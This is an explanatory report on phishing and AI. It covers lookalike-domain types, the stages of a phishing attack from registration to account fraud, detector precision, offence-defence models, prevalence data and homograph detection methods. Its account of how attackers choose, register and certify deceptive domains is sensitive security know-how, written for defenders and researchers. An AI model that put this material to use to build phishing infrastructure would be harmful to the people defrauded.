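# Does AI favour phishing attackers or defenders? Evidence from lookalike domains and lures

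## What are lookalike domains and phishing lures, and how could AI favour one side?

Phishing means deceiving someone by message into giving up credentials or money, or into running harmful software. The message, called the lure, usually links to a website that imitates one the recipient trusts. That website often sits at a lookalike domain, a domain name meant to be mistaken for another. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, generic phishing already works with little effort because an attacker who writes to enough people needs to trick only a small share of them.

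Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that learn from text, can write and classify messages. An attacker can use one to write a lure, and a mail provider can use one to judge whether a message is a lure. According to an article from USENIX, a computing association, AI was traditionally the defenders' tool, used to filter spam and phishing out of ordinary mail. Which side AI helps depends on the step of the attack, and most steps involve a domain name.

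### How to read a web address

In the URL `https://help.example.com/account`, the domain name is `help.example.com`, the part between the double slash and the next single slash. Dots divide it into labels, and authority over the name runs from right to left. The name ends in a public suffix, which Mozilla's *Public Suffix List* defines as a name under which internet users can directly register names of their own. Both `com` and `co.uk` are public suffixes. The suffix plus the one label to its left is the registrable domain, the part that someone registers and controls, which here is `example.com`. web.dev, Google's site for web developers, gives some less obvious examples: `example.org.au` is a registrable domain because `org.au` is a suffix, and `example.github.io` is one because unrelated people can each hold a name under `github.io`.

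Whoever holds the registrable domain controls what appears at every address under it. The holder can normally create subdomains, the labels further to the left, at will (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026, *ClaimMirage*). So `example.com.account.test` belongs to the holder of `account.test`, who has put a familiar name in front, and has nothing to do with `example.com`. (The ending `.test` exists for examples like this one, and nobody can register a name under it.) The site's owner also chooses the text after the single slash, so a familiar name there doesn't show who runs the site either.

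A careful reader can therefore find the suffix, read the label just to its left and ignore the rest. A phone screen may not show enough of the address to do this. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied phishing against one large financial company from October 2018 to September 2019 and found that mobile devices accounted for 62.73% of the victims' traffic.

### Kinds of lookalike domain

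Typosquatting is the registration of a likely misspelling of a domain name. Chiba and colleagues give the example of `exampel.test` for a fictional ExampleCorp, whose real site is at `example.com`. Combosquatting adds another word to the unchanged brand name, as in `example-login.test`. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2017) defines a combosquatting domain as one that contains the trademark intact and that none of five standard models of typing error could have produced.

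Someone guarding a brand can use a program to list the misspellings of a short name, because their number is finite. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) did this for the 200 brands that phishers imitated most and got 765,444 candidate names. Nobody can write an equivalent list for combosquatting, where the added words may be anything.

A homograph domain swaps in characters that look like the originals, often from another alphabet. If an attacker replaces the `a` in `example` with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, the name looks unchanged to a reader, but a computer treats it as a different name. Domain names with characters beyond the basic Latin set are called internationalised domain names (IDNs). The domain name system works with plain Latin characters, so software converts an IDN to an encoding called Punycode, which begins with `xn--`.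 The Cyrillic version of `example.test` becomes `xn--exmple-4nf.test`, which is unlikely to fool anyone, so the risk depends largely on which form the browser displays.

*The Landscape of Domain Name Typosquatting* (2016) describes two rarer types: soundsquatting, which uses words that sound alike, and bitsquatting, which relies on hardware errors rather than human ones. *DomainLynx* (2024) adds level-squatting, which places the brand in a subdomain, and notes that attackers combine several techniques in one name. Other attackers keep the name and change only the ending. Lim and colleagues judged that attackers had registered 37,533 domains to imitate USPS, the US postal service, and 15,489 of these ended in `.top`. The types also overlap, so counts from different studies can differ simply because the studies classify domains differently. For example, Lim and colleagues list a capital I in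 place of a small l under typosquatting, though it is a homograph by the definition above.

Phishing can work without a lookalike domain. Among the phishing addresses that caught at least one customer of the company Oest and colleagues studied, 27.90% had a deceptive registrable domain and 8.64% a deceptive subdomain. Another 34.76% had misleading words only after the domain name, and 28.70% had no misleading words at all.

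### One attack, from name to stolen login

Suppose an attacker wants the passwords of ExampleCorp's customers and chooses the lookalike domain `example-login.test`. Nobody can notice this choice yet. ExampleCorp could have bought the most likely names in advance, but it cannot buy every possible lookalike.

The attacker then registers the name. A registrar sells it, and the registry, which runs the top-level domain, adds it to its zone file, the list of names under that ending. Either could object to the name. Registries for generic endings such as `.com` also release copies of these lists, typically every day, so outsiders can look too. Registration is cheap. Lim and colleagues, who traced 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024, give a price of about $1 for a name under `.top` or `.shop` and $6 under `.com`. Price still seems to influence attackers. After the company Freenom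 stopped giving away names under endings such as `.tk` in early 2023, the number of `.tk` names that phishers registered fell from 10,931 in 2022 to 52 in 2024.

An attacker can avoid registering a domain by breaking into someone else's website and putting the phishing page there. The registrar then has no suspicious registration to detect, but the site's owner or hosting company might spot the page. Lim and colleagues estimate that attackers registered 66.1% of the phishing domains in their data themselves. This figure is less precise than the decimal suggests, because they counted a domain as the attacker's own if it showed at least one of four signs (a brand name, a known squatting pattern, a random-looking string, or purchase in bulk) and treated every other domain as hacked. This method would misclassify a hacked legitimate site with an odd name or an attacker's domain with a bland one.

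The attacker next gets a TLS certificate, the signed file that lets a browser open an encrypted connection to a named domain. The issuer checks that the applicant controls `example-login.test`, which the attacker does, so visitors get a normal secure connection. Newly issued certificates also go into public, append-only Certificate Transparency logs, which ExampleCorp could watch for its own name.

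The attacker needs little skill to build the page, since ready-made phishing kits are on sale. The hosting company could notice the copy, and so could ExampleCorp. Oest and colleagues observed that phishing pages often load images or scripts from the real company's servers, or send the victim back to the real site afterwards. Both leave traces in the company's own logs. Using these logs, they could observe 39.1% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at their partner company. The earliest visits, which they took to be attackers testing their pages, came about an hour before the first victim.

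The attacker writes the lure and sends it. The mail provider's filter can examine the text, the sender and the link, and a wary recipient can report the message. But the filter may never encounter the lookalike domain itself. Of the reported emails that Oest and colleagues could match to a phishing page, only 3.99% contained that page's address, and the others led there through redirects. A tool that is good at catching lures may therefore not help to catch lookalike domains, and vice versa.

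When a recipient clicks a phishing link, the last automatic check is the browser comparing the address with a blocklist of known phishing sites. The timing favours the attacker because the first victim arrived, on average, almost nine hours before anyone detected the site. By the time of detection, the attack had already drawn 62.73% of its eventual victims. Once browser warnings appeared, they cut the attacks' effectiveness to 43.55% of its earlier level within two hours. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last.

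Lim and colleagues report far longer delays, with a median of 16.3 days from when an attacker registers a domain to when it appears on a blocklist. The shorter delays in the other study are measured from the first victim. The studies cover different years and targets, so subtracting one figure from the other gives only a rough estimate, but together they suggest that many lookalike domains exist for days before they do any harm. A defender who watched registrations would have that time to act.

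Finally, the attacker uses or sells the stolen login. At least 7.42% of the visitors whom the financial company could match to an account later had a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after the visit and sometimes within an hour. At this stage, the defender is the company itself, which can spot a strange login or lock the accounts of customers who visited a phishing page.

### Measuring a detector

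At nearly every step, then, someone could run a detector, and its quality takes at least two numbers to describe. The detection rate is the share of phishing items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags. Neither one answers the question an analyst with a queue of alerts will ask, which is how many of the flagged items really are phishing. That share is the precision, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all examined items that are phishing:

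precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A detector that catches 95% of phishing and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail has a precision of 99% in a laboratory test where half the messages are phishing, meaning that 99% of the messages it flags are phishing. Among a million real messages, of which 1,000 are phishing, it would flag 950 phishing messages and 9,990 legitimate ones, so its precision would fall to 8.7%. Catching every phishing message would raise that only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. For rare events such as phishing, the false-positive rate is usually the first number to check, and it depends on which legitimate items the testers chose. Chiba and colleagues measured false alerts on the official domains of 64 brands, mostly technology and software services.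 The rate might well be higher for small shops with hyphens in their names.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much attackers gain for a given amount of effort by each side. The idea comes from the study of war, where a rule of thumb holds that an invader needs three times the defender's strength. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, shows that people have since used the term to mean many things, including the temptation to attack, the money each side spends, the damage done and the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable. He also sees little use in establishing which side is ahead, since the aim would be to push the balance towards defence either way, and thinks it more useful to ask whether and how AI shifts it.

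Phishing supports his view. He collects nine arguments for each side, including that attackers need only one success and that attackers must get through every defence. Both are true of ExampleCorp. One careless click among a thousand customers gives the attacker a password, but that password may be worthless if the login also requires a code from the customer's phone. An overall verdict would have to weigh such arguments against each other, while a shift towards one side shows up in numbers that people can track. Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict, made a similar point about security statistics in an email that Schneier quotes in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*: "trends are what matter, not specifics".

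Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled attacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws and found that growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain that a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who spends enough can find them all. This probably doesn't carry over to phishing, because a defender can't exhaust the possible lures or the words that can be joined to a brand name.

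A model by Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, fits better. Let q be the chance that an attack succeeds, a the amount of AI the attacker deploys and d the amount the defender deploys. The balance is then the ratio of what one more unit does for each side:

R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d)

If R is below 1, a further unit of defensive AI lowers the risk by more than a further unit of offensive AI raises it. Under Bono's assumptions R splits into two terms:

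R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)·d·s) / (h(a)·δ(a)·s) + |δ′(a)|·d / δ(a)

Here h is the factor by which AI strengthens an attack, δ is what a unit of defensive AI achieves (it shrinks as the attacker adapts), and s scales how well the defence works. The left-hand term covers gains that work against anybody, such as a more persuasive lure. The right-hand term covers gains from weakening a particular defence, such as a filter, and is zero if there is no such defence. Both terms grow with d, so a defender's use of AI raises the attacker's return on AI. This is theory, without phishing data behind it. Bono also measures a and d as intensities of use, not prices, so R alone cannot settle what the contest costs.

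Put to phishing, Lohn's question comes down to four things that researchers can measure. One is how often people click. The click rate is the share of recipients who follow the link, and it means little unless the study states whether it divides by messages sent or by messages delivered. Another is how often detectors catch the attack, at a stated false-positive rate. These two multiply:

clicks per 1,000 messages sent = 1,000 × (1 − detection rate) × click rate among messages delivered

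If an attacker sends 1,000 lures, defenders detect 90% of them, and people click on 5% of the rest, the attacker gets five clicks. If AI doubles the click rate to 10% and raises detection to 95%, the attacker still gets five. A study that measures only clicks or only detection can therefore report a large effect of AI without showing which side it favours.

The third measure is what each side pays, because an attacker who gets the same five clicks for a tenth of the money can send ten times as many messages. The fourth is how fast each side adopts AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because they lack standard ways to check the tools' quality, a constraint that attackers do not face. Murphy and Stone add that defenders vary widely, citing British government figures that 40% of UK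 businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

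## How common are lookalike domains, and how many are used for phishing?

Published estimates of the share of lookalike domains that are malicious differ by a factor of about 300. *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (Agten, Joosen and colleagues, 2015) classed 79% of the active misspellings of popular sites as malicious, while *Squatspotting* (Wung, Kranig and colleagues, 2025) found about 0.25% for a much wider set of lookalikes. Both figures are defensible, but the two teams counted different names and defined "malicious" differently. Any assessment of whether AI has changed the rate has to account for those differences first.

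### How researchers count lookalikes

Researchers usually start with a list of popular sites and a program that generates names a person could mistake for each one. The program looks up each name in the domain name system and keeps those that resolve, meaning the system returns a server address. The researchers then try to work out what each name is used for, mostly by loading its web page and sorting the pages into groups.

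The number of lookalike variants depends heavily on which changes are counted. If a typing error means adding, dropping or replacing one character, or swapping two adjacent characters, then 550 valid names are one error away from `example` under `.com` alone. Agten and colleagues used only five common types of typo, such as doubling a letter or hitting a neighbouring key, and generated 28,179 names for 500 sites, about 56 per site. Wung and colleagues allowed any one or two errors, any other domain ending, added words, words that sound alike, and some combinations of these.

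Studies of the top few hundred sites cover only a small part of all lookalikes, because typosquatters also target less popular sites. A 2008 study found that typosquatters lost interest quickly as sites became less popular, but Agten and colleagues saw no such decline among the 500 most visited sites of 2013. They also cite Szurdi and colleagues, who found that about 40% of the possible misspellings of `.com` names were in use even near the bottom of the million most popular sites in 2014.

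### What 2.3 million lookalikes were doing in 2024

Wung and colleagues took the top 1,000 sites in Tranco, a public ranking of popular domains, and dropped those with names shorter than six characters, partly because short names resemble many innocent ones. This left 721 sites. In September 2024 they searched three sources for lookalikes: domain records that the security company Rapid7 collects by scanning the internet, the Certificate Transparency logs, and names they generated and looked up themselves. For combosquatting they could use only the first two. They found 2,305,556 lookalikes that resolved, or about 3,200 per site.

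Almost half of these (49%) combined one typing error with a different ending. Another 27% added text to the brand name and changed the ending, while 15% added text but kept the original ending. Only 2% had just one typing error and the original ending. A name can fit several types, so the shares overlap.

The team then ran each name through a series of tests and gave it the first label that fitted:

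1. Some names pointed to a private address, which nobody can reach from the public internet.
2. A name was malicious if it was on Google's Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites. The same label went to other names on the same server, provided the server showed the same page for every name.
3. A name belonged to the real company if it shared a network operator and name servers (the machines that answer for a domain) with the real site. It was defensive if it sent visitors on to that site and benign if it did something else.
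4. A parked domain has no content of its own and typically shows advertisements or a for-sale notice. The team recognised many of these from the records of 82 known parking services.
5. For the rest, the team compared screenshots, taken in October 2024, with those of known parking pages, and checked about 300 large groups of similar pages by hand. Whatever remained either redirected to the real site or was an unrelated business.

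With some of the smaller categories merged, the result was as follows.

| What the name was doing | Names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no web page and gave no other clue | 1,106,564 | 48.0% |
| Parked | 557,910 | 24.2% |
| Pointed to a private address | 374,776 | 16.3% |
| Hosted an unrelated legitimate site | 230,390 | 10.0% |
| Defensive, or redirected to the real site | 21,068 | 0.9% |
| Had moved to a new server | 6,155 | 0.3% |
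| Malicious | 5,739 | 0.25% |
| Served the real company in some other way | 2,954 | 0.1% |

The malicious names consist of 3,727 on Google's list and 2,012 that shared a server with one of those. Google listed over 96% of the 3,727 for social engineering, a category that includes phishing. Combosquatting was the most common technique among the malicious names, which fits the 2017 paper *Hiding in Plain Sight*, which linked combosquatting to a range of security threats. Wung and colleagues infer that attackers prefer a name that looks like a special service of the real company to one that passes for its main address.

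The 0.25% malicious share depends on which names are counted. Nearly half of the names showed no page, and their purpose is unknown. Among the roughly 650,000 names with a page, the malicious share was about 0.9%. Some of the 2.3 million names may not be registered. Of those that showed no page, 233,104 relied on name servers that appear to belong to the registries of three small country endings, `.ws`, `.vg` and `.la`. A registry can set its servers to return an address for every name under its ending, including names that nobody has bought. Wung and colleagues think it more likely that the names without a page have owners who are not using them yet.

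The numerator is probably too low. Phishing sites are online only briefly, and a crawl in one month catches only those on a blocklist at the time. The six-character rule also excludes `usps`, `apple` and `dhl`, the three brand names found most often in phishing domains, according to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025).

### Why an earlier study got 79%

Agten and colleagues visited their 28,179 lookalike domains every day from April to October 2013. Of these, 17,172 led to a web page at least once, and 13,526 of those (79%) hosted something malicious on at least one day. But they counted a page as malicious even if it only showed advertisements, offered the domain for sale, or forwarded the visitor to the real site to collect a commission, and they acknowledged that most of this is in a legal grey area. Advertising pages made up 50.55% of everything they collected, while scams, the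 category nearest to phishing, made up 2.40%.

If the same rule is applied, counting parked names as malicious and leaving out names without a web page, the malicious share in Wung and colleagues' 2024 result rises from 0.25% to about 61%. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from their definitions, and comparing them can't show whether typosquatting became more or less harmful in between.

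By visiting the domains daily, the team saw an average of 1,239 switches a week from one malicious use to another, for example from advertising to a scam, which a single crawl would miss. About 65% of the malicious domains kept to one use for the whole seven months, while others changed up to 79 times. Some showed a different kind of page on every visit. The team found no phishing on misspellings of the three banks in their list, but those banks had 131 malicious misspellings between them, and any of these could have turned to phishing the next day. A lookalike that is only parked could therefore still become a phishing site.

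Few companies bought such names to protect themselves. Of the 500 sites, 344 had no defensive registrations at all.

### Parked domains have become riskier to visit

About a quarter of the names in *Squatspotting* were parked, and parked pages can be harmful. In experiments by the security company Infoblox, over 90% of visits to parked domains led to scams, malware or other unwanted content (Krebs on Security, 2025). Researchers in 2014 had put the figure below 5%.

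Visitors on a home connection went through a chain of redirects that profiled their device, while those using a VPN or a non-residential address saw an ordinary parking page. A crawler on a university or data-centre network would probably see the harmless page too, so screenshot studies may understate the danger. The 90% figure still cannot be applied to all 557,910 parked names, because 163,730 of them showed no page at all.

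Most of these redirects do not lead to password phishing, but some of the domains' owners also do more harmful things. Infoblox found that one owner of nearly 3,000 lookalike domains had set up a mail server on a misspelling of Gmail's domain, and so receives email that people send there by mistake. Recent email scams carrying malware also used that domain.

Infoblox links this change to Google's decision in early 2025 to stop placing ads on parked pages unless advertisers opted in. Domain owners who lost that income had a reason to sell their traffic to less scrupulous buyers, so AI is not the obvious cause.

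### How much phishing uses a lookalike domain

To find what share of phishing depends on lookalike domains, researchers have to start from reported phishing and examine the domains, rather than start from lookalikes. Interisle, a consulting firm that publishes yearly phishing counts, did this with nearly four million reports from May 2024 to April 2025. It counted 1,963,390 attacks, defining an attack as one phishing site aimed at one brand.

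Interisle judged that about 70% of these attacks ran on domains that attackers had registered for the purpose. Another 13% used subdomain providers, companies that let customers put a page under a domain the company owns, often for free. The remaining 17% or so were mostly on hacked legitimate sites. This share is the least certain because Interisle, like Lim and colleagues, treats a domain as hacked unless it finds signs that an attacker registered it (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026, *Phishing Landscape 2026*).

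Of the phishing domains, 77% were registered for phishing, somewhat above the 66.1% that Lim and colleagues estimated for an overlapping period. The newest quarterly figures, in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* tables, which Interisle compiles, cover May to July 2026. In that quarter, attackers had registered 81% of the phishing domains, and 7% of attacks used subdomain providers.

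However, most of these purpose-registered domains don't imitate anyone. Of the 1,542,922 phishing domains in Interisle's 2025 report, only 8.9% contained a well-known brand name spelled exactly. This is a minimum for lookalikes, because Interisle did not search for misspellings. Oest and colleagues' figure of 27.90% for deceptive registrable domains covers a broader range of misleading names, but only in attacks on one company. The share of phishing that uses a lookalike registrable domain is probably between 10% and 30%, and varies considerably by brand.

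One campaign can change the figure. The string "USPS" appeared in 32,353 phishing domains, nearly a quarter of all those with an exact brand name. But Interisle traced attacks on the postal service to 62,197 domains, so about half of them probably didn't include the brand name. Interisle explains that attackers can leave it out because many people can't pick out the domain in a web address, and some never look at the address.

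Even a perfect detector of imitated brand names would miss most phishing sites. Defenders would have to find those through the page, the message or the pattern of registration.

Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) reports that buyers registered nearly 85 million names under generic endings in 2025, and that 8.5 million of them were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. That is one in ten, compared with one in 400 of the lookalikes in *Squatspotting*. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the blocklists also cover spam and malware, and *Squatspotting* counted names of any age, including many that have sat unused for years. A defender who screens new registrations therefore faces a much higher base rate of abuse than one who screens every name that resembles a brand.

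### Disputes over domain names

A trademark owner who finds a lookalike domain can try to take it over without going to court, under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, handled a record 6,282 domain cases in 2025, slightly more than the 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO is one of five organisations that decide such cases, and GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that the number of decisions across all five fell very slightly that year.

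Some of these cases involve phishing. In one, the user of the disputed domain nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. But Interisle found 137,860 phishing domains containing an exact brand name, far more than the 6,282 dispute cases, and filing a dispute makes little sense for a site that will be gone within a day. The flat number of disputes is therefore weak evidence that phishing is flat too.

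### Has anything changed since 2022 that AI would explain?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any effect of language models on phishing should appear from 2023 onwards. The longest-running public counts come from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association whose members report phishing sites and emails. The figures below compare the same quarter of each year to remove seasonal swings. They come from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and earlier reports in the series.

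| April to June | Phishing sites | Different email subject lines | Brands attacked in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.28 million | not compared | not compared |
| 2024 | 877,536 | 96,052 | 301 |
| 2025 | 1,130,393 | 80,362 | 345 |
| 2026 | 1,069,681 | 83,951 | 552 |

The number of phishing sites has not risen steadily. It was highest in 2023, when criminals had had little time to adopt language models. June 2026 was the busiest month since April 2023, with 425,808 sites, but the second-quarter total was lower than in 2025. APWG's counts also depend on what people manage to report. In 2024 it suspected that email providers were making reporting harder, and it still describes mail systems that block users from forwarding phishing messages.

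Other counts disagree with APWG's and with each other. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* reports that phishing seen by the security company Zscaler fell by roughly 20% in both 2024 and 2025, after a peak of over 2 billion blocked hits in 2023. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that the volume of phishing email fell from April to June 2026, while APWG's count of sites rose. These sources count different things (sites, blocked hits and emails), and a shift from mass mailing to smaller campaigns could push the counts in opposite directions.

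In Interisle's series, phishing attacks grew by 3% in the year to April 2025, and the Cybercrime Information Center's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026) then reported a 56% increase in October 2026. The Center's count jumped suddenly to about 1.35 million attacks from May to July 2025, nearly three times the quarterly average of the preceding year, and was only about 7% higher in the same quarter a year later. Criminals are unlikely to have taken up AI all at once in the spring of 2025. Interisle warns that new data sources always increase the number of phishing sites found, and a few very large campaigns could have had the same effect.

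Subject lines are a more direct test, because lures should become more varied if language models make it easy to write many different ones. APWG counted fewer different subject lines in 2026 than in 2024, although obstacles to reporting affect this count more than any other.

Among these series, only the number of brands phishers imitate has changed as AI might lead one to expect. It rose by 60% between June 2025 and June 2026, and half of the 941 brands imitated in the second quarter of 2026 suffered five attacks or fewer. Copying an obscure regional company's website used to take effort and bring little return. Strutt and Piscitello point out that some hosting companies now offer AI tools that can produce nearly identical copies of a brand's pages, with working login forms. But phishing-as-a-service, in which criminals rent out ready-made sites and sending tools, also reduces that effort.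 The Cybercrime Information Center's own count of brands barely changed between early and mid-2026, from 1,610 to 1,598.

Explanations other than AI are even stronger for the growth in phishing domains. The number of these domains rose by 38% in the year to April 2025, and much of that came from cheap names that attackers bought in bulk. The `.xin` ending went from 9 reported phishing domains to 42,724 in a year, mostly because a Chinese phishing-as-a-service operation sent Americans text messages about unpaid road tolls. The share of phishing domains bought in bulk grew from 27% to 37%. In the largest batch, someone registered 17,591 names at one registrar in ten hours. Nearly all were eight random letters, which a few lines of ordinary code can generate.

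## How well can software and people spot domains built from lookalike letters?

A homograph domain can fool a careful reader who knows which part of an address matters, because the substituted characters may look exactly like the originals. Software can easily tell the characters apart, but it has more trouble working out which ones a person would confuse and which names that look like a brand are harmless.

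### Why two different names can look the same

The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, called its code point, and a font supplies its shape on screen. The Latin `a` is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter of the same shape is U+0430. Many fonts draw the two identically, though how alike two characters look depends on the font and text size. Some lookalikes don't need a second alphabet, such as a zero in place of the letter `o`.

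Punycode exposes the difference between alphabets because it works on the code points and ignores the shapes. It keeps the basic Latin letters of a label in their order and packs everything else into a suffix. In `xn--exmple-4nf`, the Cyrillic version of `example`, the six remaining Latin letters are `exmple`, and `4nf` is a compact way of writing the number 6,610:

(1,072 − 128) × 7 + 2 = 6,610

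Here 1,072 is the code point of the Cyrillic letter in decimal, and 128 is the first code point outside the basic set. The 7 is the number of places to insert a letter into `exmple`, and the 2 means that the Cyrillic letter goes after the `x`. Software can reverse the calculation, so the Punycode form always identifies the exact characters.

If browsers always displayed Punycode, they would expose every homograph that uses another alphabet, but they would also make every IDN unreadable, including legitimate ones. *Influences of Human Demographics, Brand Familiarity and Security Backgrounds on Homograph Recognition* (2019) counts more than 7.5 million registered IDNs. The policy would also do nothing about lookalikes in plain Latin characters, which Punycode leaves unchanged. And according to *Improving Homograph Attack Classification* (2020), people who have clicked a link often look at the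 page and not at the address bar.

In 2020, researchers asked why Mozilla's Firefox browser displayed certain lookalike names in full. A developer replied that the Turkish dotless `ı` is a distinct letter, that blocking it would discriminate against many valid Turkish words, and that "it's the World Wide Web, not the English Web".

### How a browser chooses which form to show

Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* documents the rules for the Chrome browser. Chrome examines each label of a domain name separately and shows Punycode if the label fails any of a series of checks. The main ones are:

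1. Every character must be on Unicode's list of characters suitable for identifiers, and must not be on Chrome's own list of banned characters.
2. A label may not mix Latin, Cyrillic and Greek letters. Basic Latin letters may appear beside Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.
3. A label may not mix digits from different number systems or contain invisible characters.
4. A label fails if all its letters come from another alphabet but resemble Latin ones, unless the domain's ending is one where that alphabet is normal, such as `.ru` for Cyrillic.
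5. A label fails if, once Chrome has removed accents and replaced each character with its standard lookalike, the registrable domain matches one on a list of top domains.

The fourth check deals with a weakness in the second. In April 2017 Xudong Zheng, a security researcher, registered a name that looked like `apple.com` but consisted entirely of Cyrillic letters, so it did not mix alphabets. According to Punycoder's *IDN homograph attack*, a reference page last updated in September 2026, Chrome, Firefox and Opera all displayed the name as the Apple lookalike, and Chrome fixed this in version 58.

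Chrome also shows a full-page warning before loading a site whose name resembles one of the 500 top domains or a site the user has recently engaged with. Customers of a small bank that isn't a top domain therefore get some protection, but those who haven't used its site for a long time probably get none. Chrome skips the warning for sites that the user already visits fairly often. The warning can also appear on legitimate sites. If a company owns both `example.com` and `éxample.com`, Chrome may block the accented one unless it redirects visitors to the main site.

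Other browsers have similar rules. Edge has used Chrome's policy since 2020. Firefox checks combinations of alphabets, confusable letters and digits, and the placement of accents. Safari checks for permitted alphabets and lookalike characters, with exceptions for certain domain endings.

### Looking names up in a table

Chrome's fifth check relies on a method from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard that comes with a long table of confusable characters. For each character, the table gives a prototype, which is the character (or short string) that stands for a whole group of lookalikes. To compare two names, software reduces each one to a "skeleton":

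1. Split accented letters into a letter and an accent.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. The joined letter `œ`, for example, becomes `oe`.
4. Split accented letters again, in case the third step added any.

If the skeletons match, the names are confusable. The standard's own example is the word "scope" in Latin letters and a string of five Cyrillic letters that looks the same:

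| Letter seen | Code point in the Latin string | Code point in the Cyrillic string | Prototype for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | U+0073 | U+0455 | s |
| c | U+0063 | U+0441 | c |
| o | U+006F | U+043E | o |
| p | U+0070 | U+0440 | p |
| e | U+0065 | U+0435 | e |

Neither string has accents or invisible characters, so only the third step changes anything. Both skeletons are `scope`, so the method matches the two strings even though they share no characters. A check for mixed alphabets would have passed the second string, since it is wholly Cyrillic.

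A match doesn't prove an attack. The Consortium notes that a Cyrillic string resembling the English word "circle" would be appropriate under the Russian ending `.рф` but might deserve a warning under `.com`. The table also links so many Latin and Cyrillic letters that a program flagging every name with a possible lookalike in the other alphabet would flag many legitimate ones.

The method needs little processing, because software computes each name's skeleton once and then looks it up among the skeletons of protected names. Its main weakness is that it misses any pair of lookalike characters that nobody has put in the table. It also doesn't measure how similar two characters are. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the method treats the first and third as confusable too, even if nobody would mix them up.

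### Comparing pictures of names

Image methods don't need a list of confusable characters. Software draws each domain name as a picture and measures how much it resembles pictures of well-known names. Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names* (2018), did this with a fixed formula called the structural similarity index:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

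For two pictures x and y, μ is the average brightness, σ² is how much the brightness varies, and σₓᵧ is how closely their patterns of light and dark match. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by a number close to zero. Two identical pictures score 1. Liu and colleagues compared each IDN with 1,000 popular domains and called it a homograph if its highest score exceeded 0.95. They chose this threshold by looking at examples and judging when the difference became obvious.

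The team checked 1.47 million IDNs, which took nearly 1.5 billion comparisons. These ran for 102 hours on one machine with 4 GB of memory, or about 4,000 comparisons a second. That was practical for a one-off survey, but a table lookup would have taken far less computing.

A neural network can replace the formula. Developers train it on pairs of pictures, some of lookalikes and some of names that nobody would confuse, until it converts each picture into a list of numbers close to the lists of its lookalikes. To check a new name, software converts its picture and searches for the nearest protected name. The network can learn which differences readers overlook, such as a faint dot under a letter, while the formula only compares patterns of light and dark. But the network needs labelled training pairs, and its mistakes are harder to trace than a wrong line in a table. Like the formula, it can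 only protect the names someone gives it.

### Scoring how many people a name would mislead

In *DomainScouter*, Chiba, Akiyama Hasegawa and colleagues scored each deceptive IDN by the number of users it would probably mislead. Such a score has to account for the size of the imitated site's audience as well as the appearance of the name. A perfect imitation of a domain that a thousand people know can mislead at most a thousand, while a mediocre imitation of one with a hundred million users could mislead many more. Defenders can use the scores to start with the names likely to mislead the most people, which neither a table match nor a similarity score makes possible on its own.

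The team applied DomainScouter to over 4.4 million IDNs under 570 domain endings and ran online surveys of how people perceive such names. They found many deceptive names that earlier work had not explored, including imitations of non-English brands and names that combined lookalike letters with other kinds of squatting. Estimating how people will react is harder than comparing shapes, so the score's accuracy is limited by the quality of the surveys and popularity figures it uses.

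### How many homograph domains people have registered

Liu and colleagues extracted their 1.47 million IDNs in autumn 2017 from 154 million domain names under `.com`, `.net`, `.org` and 53 endings in non-Latin scripts. Blocklists contained 6,241 of the IDNs, or 0.42%. Many of these weren't imitating anyone. Some of the Chinese ones, for example, advertised online gambling, which is illegal in China.

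The image comparison found 1,516 homographs of the top 1,000 sites, including 91 that looked exactly like the original. Only 100 were on a blocklist, and the team could attribute only 73 to the brand owners. When the researchers checked 100 of these domains by hand, 34 didn't resolve, 10 returned errors, 30 were parked or for sale, and 11 hosted test pages. They identified one clear attack, on a Chinese payment service. Homographs were a small part of the lookalike problem. *Squatspotting* later found 2.3 million lookalikes of all kinds for just 721 sites.

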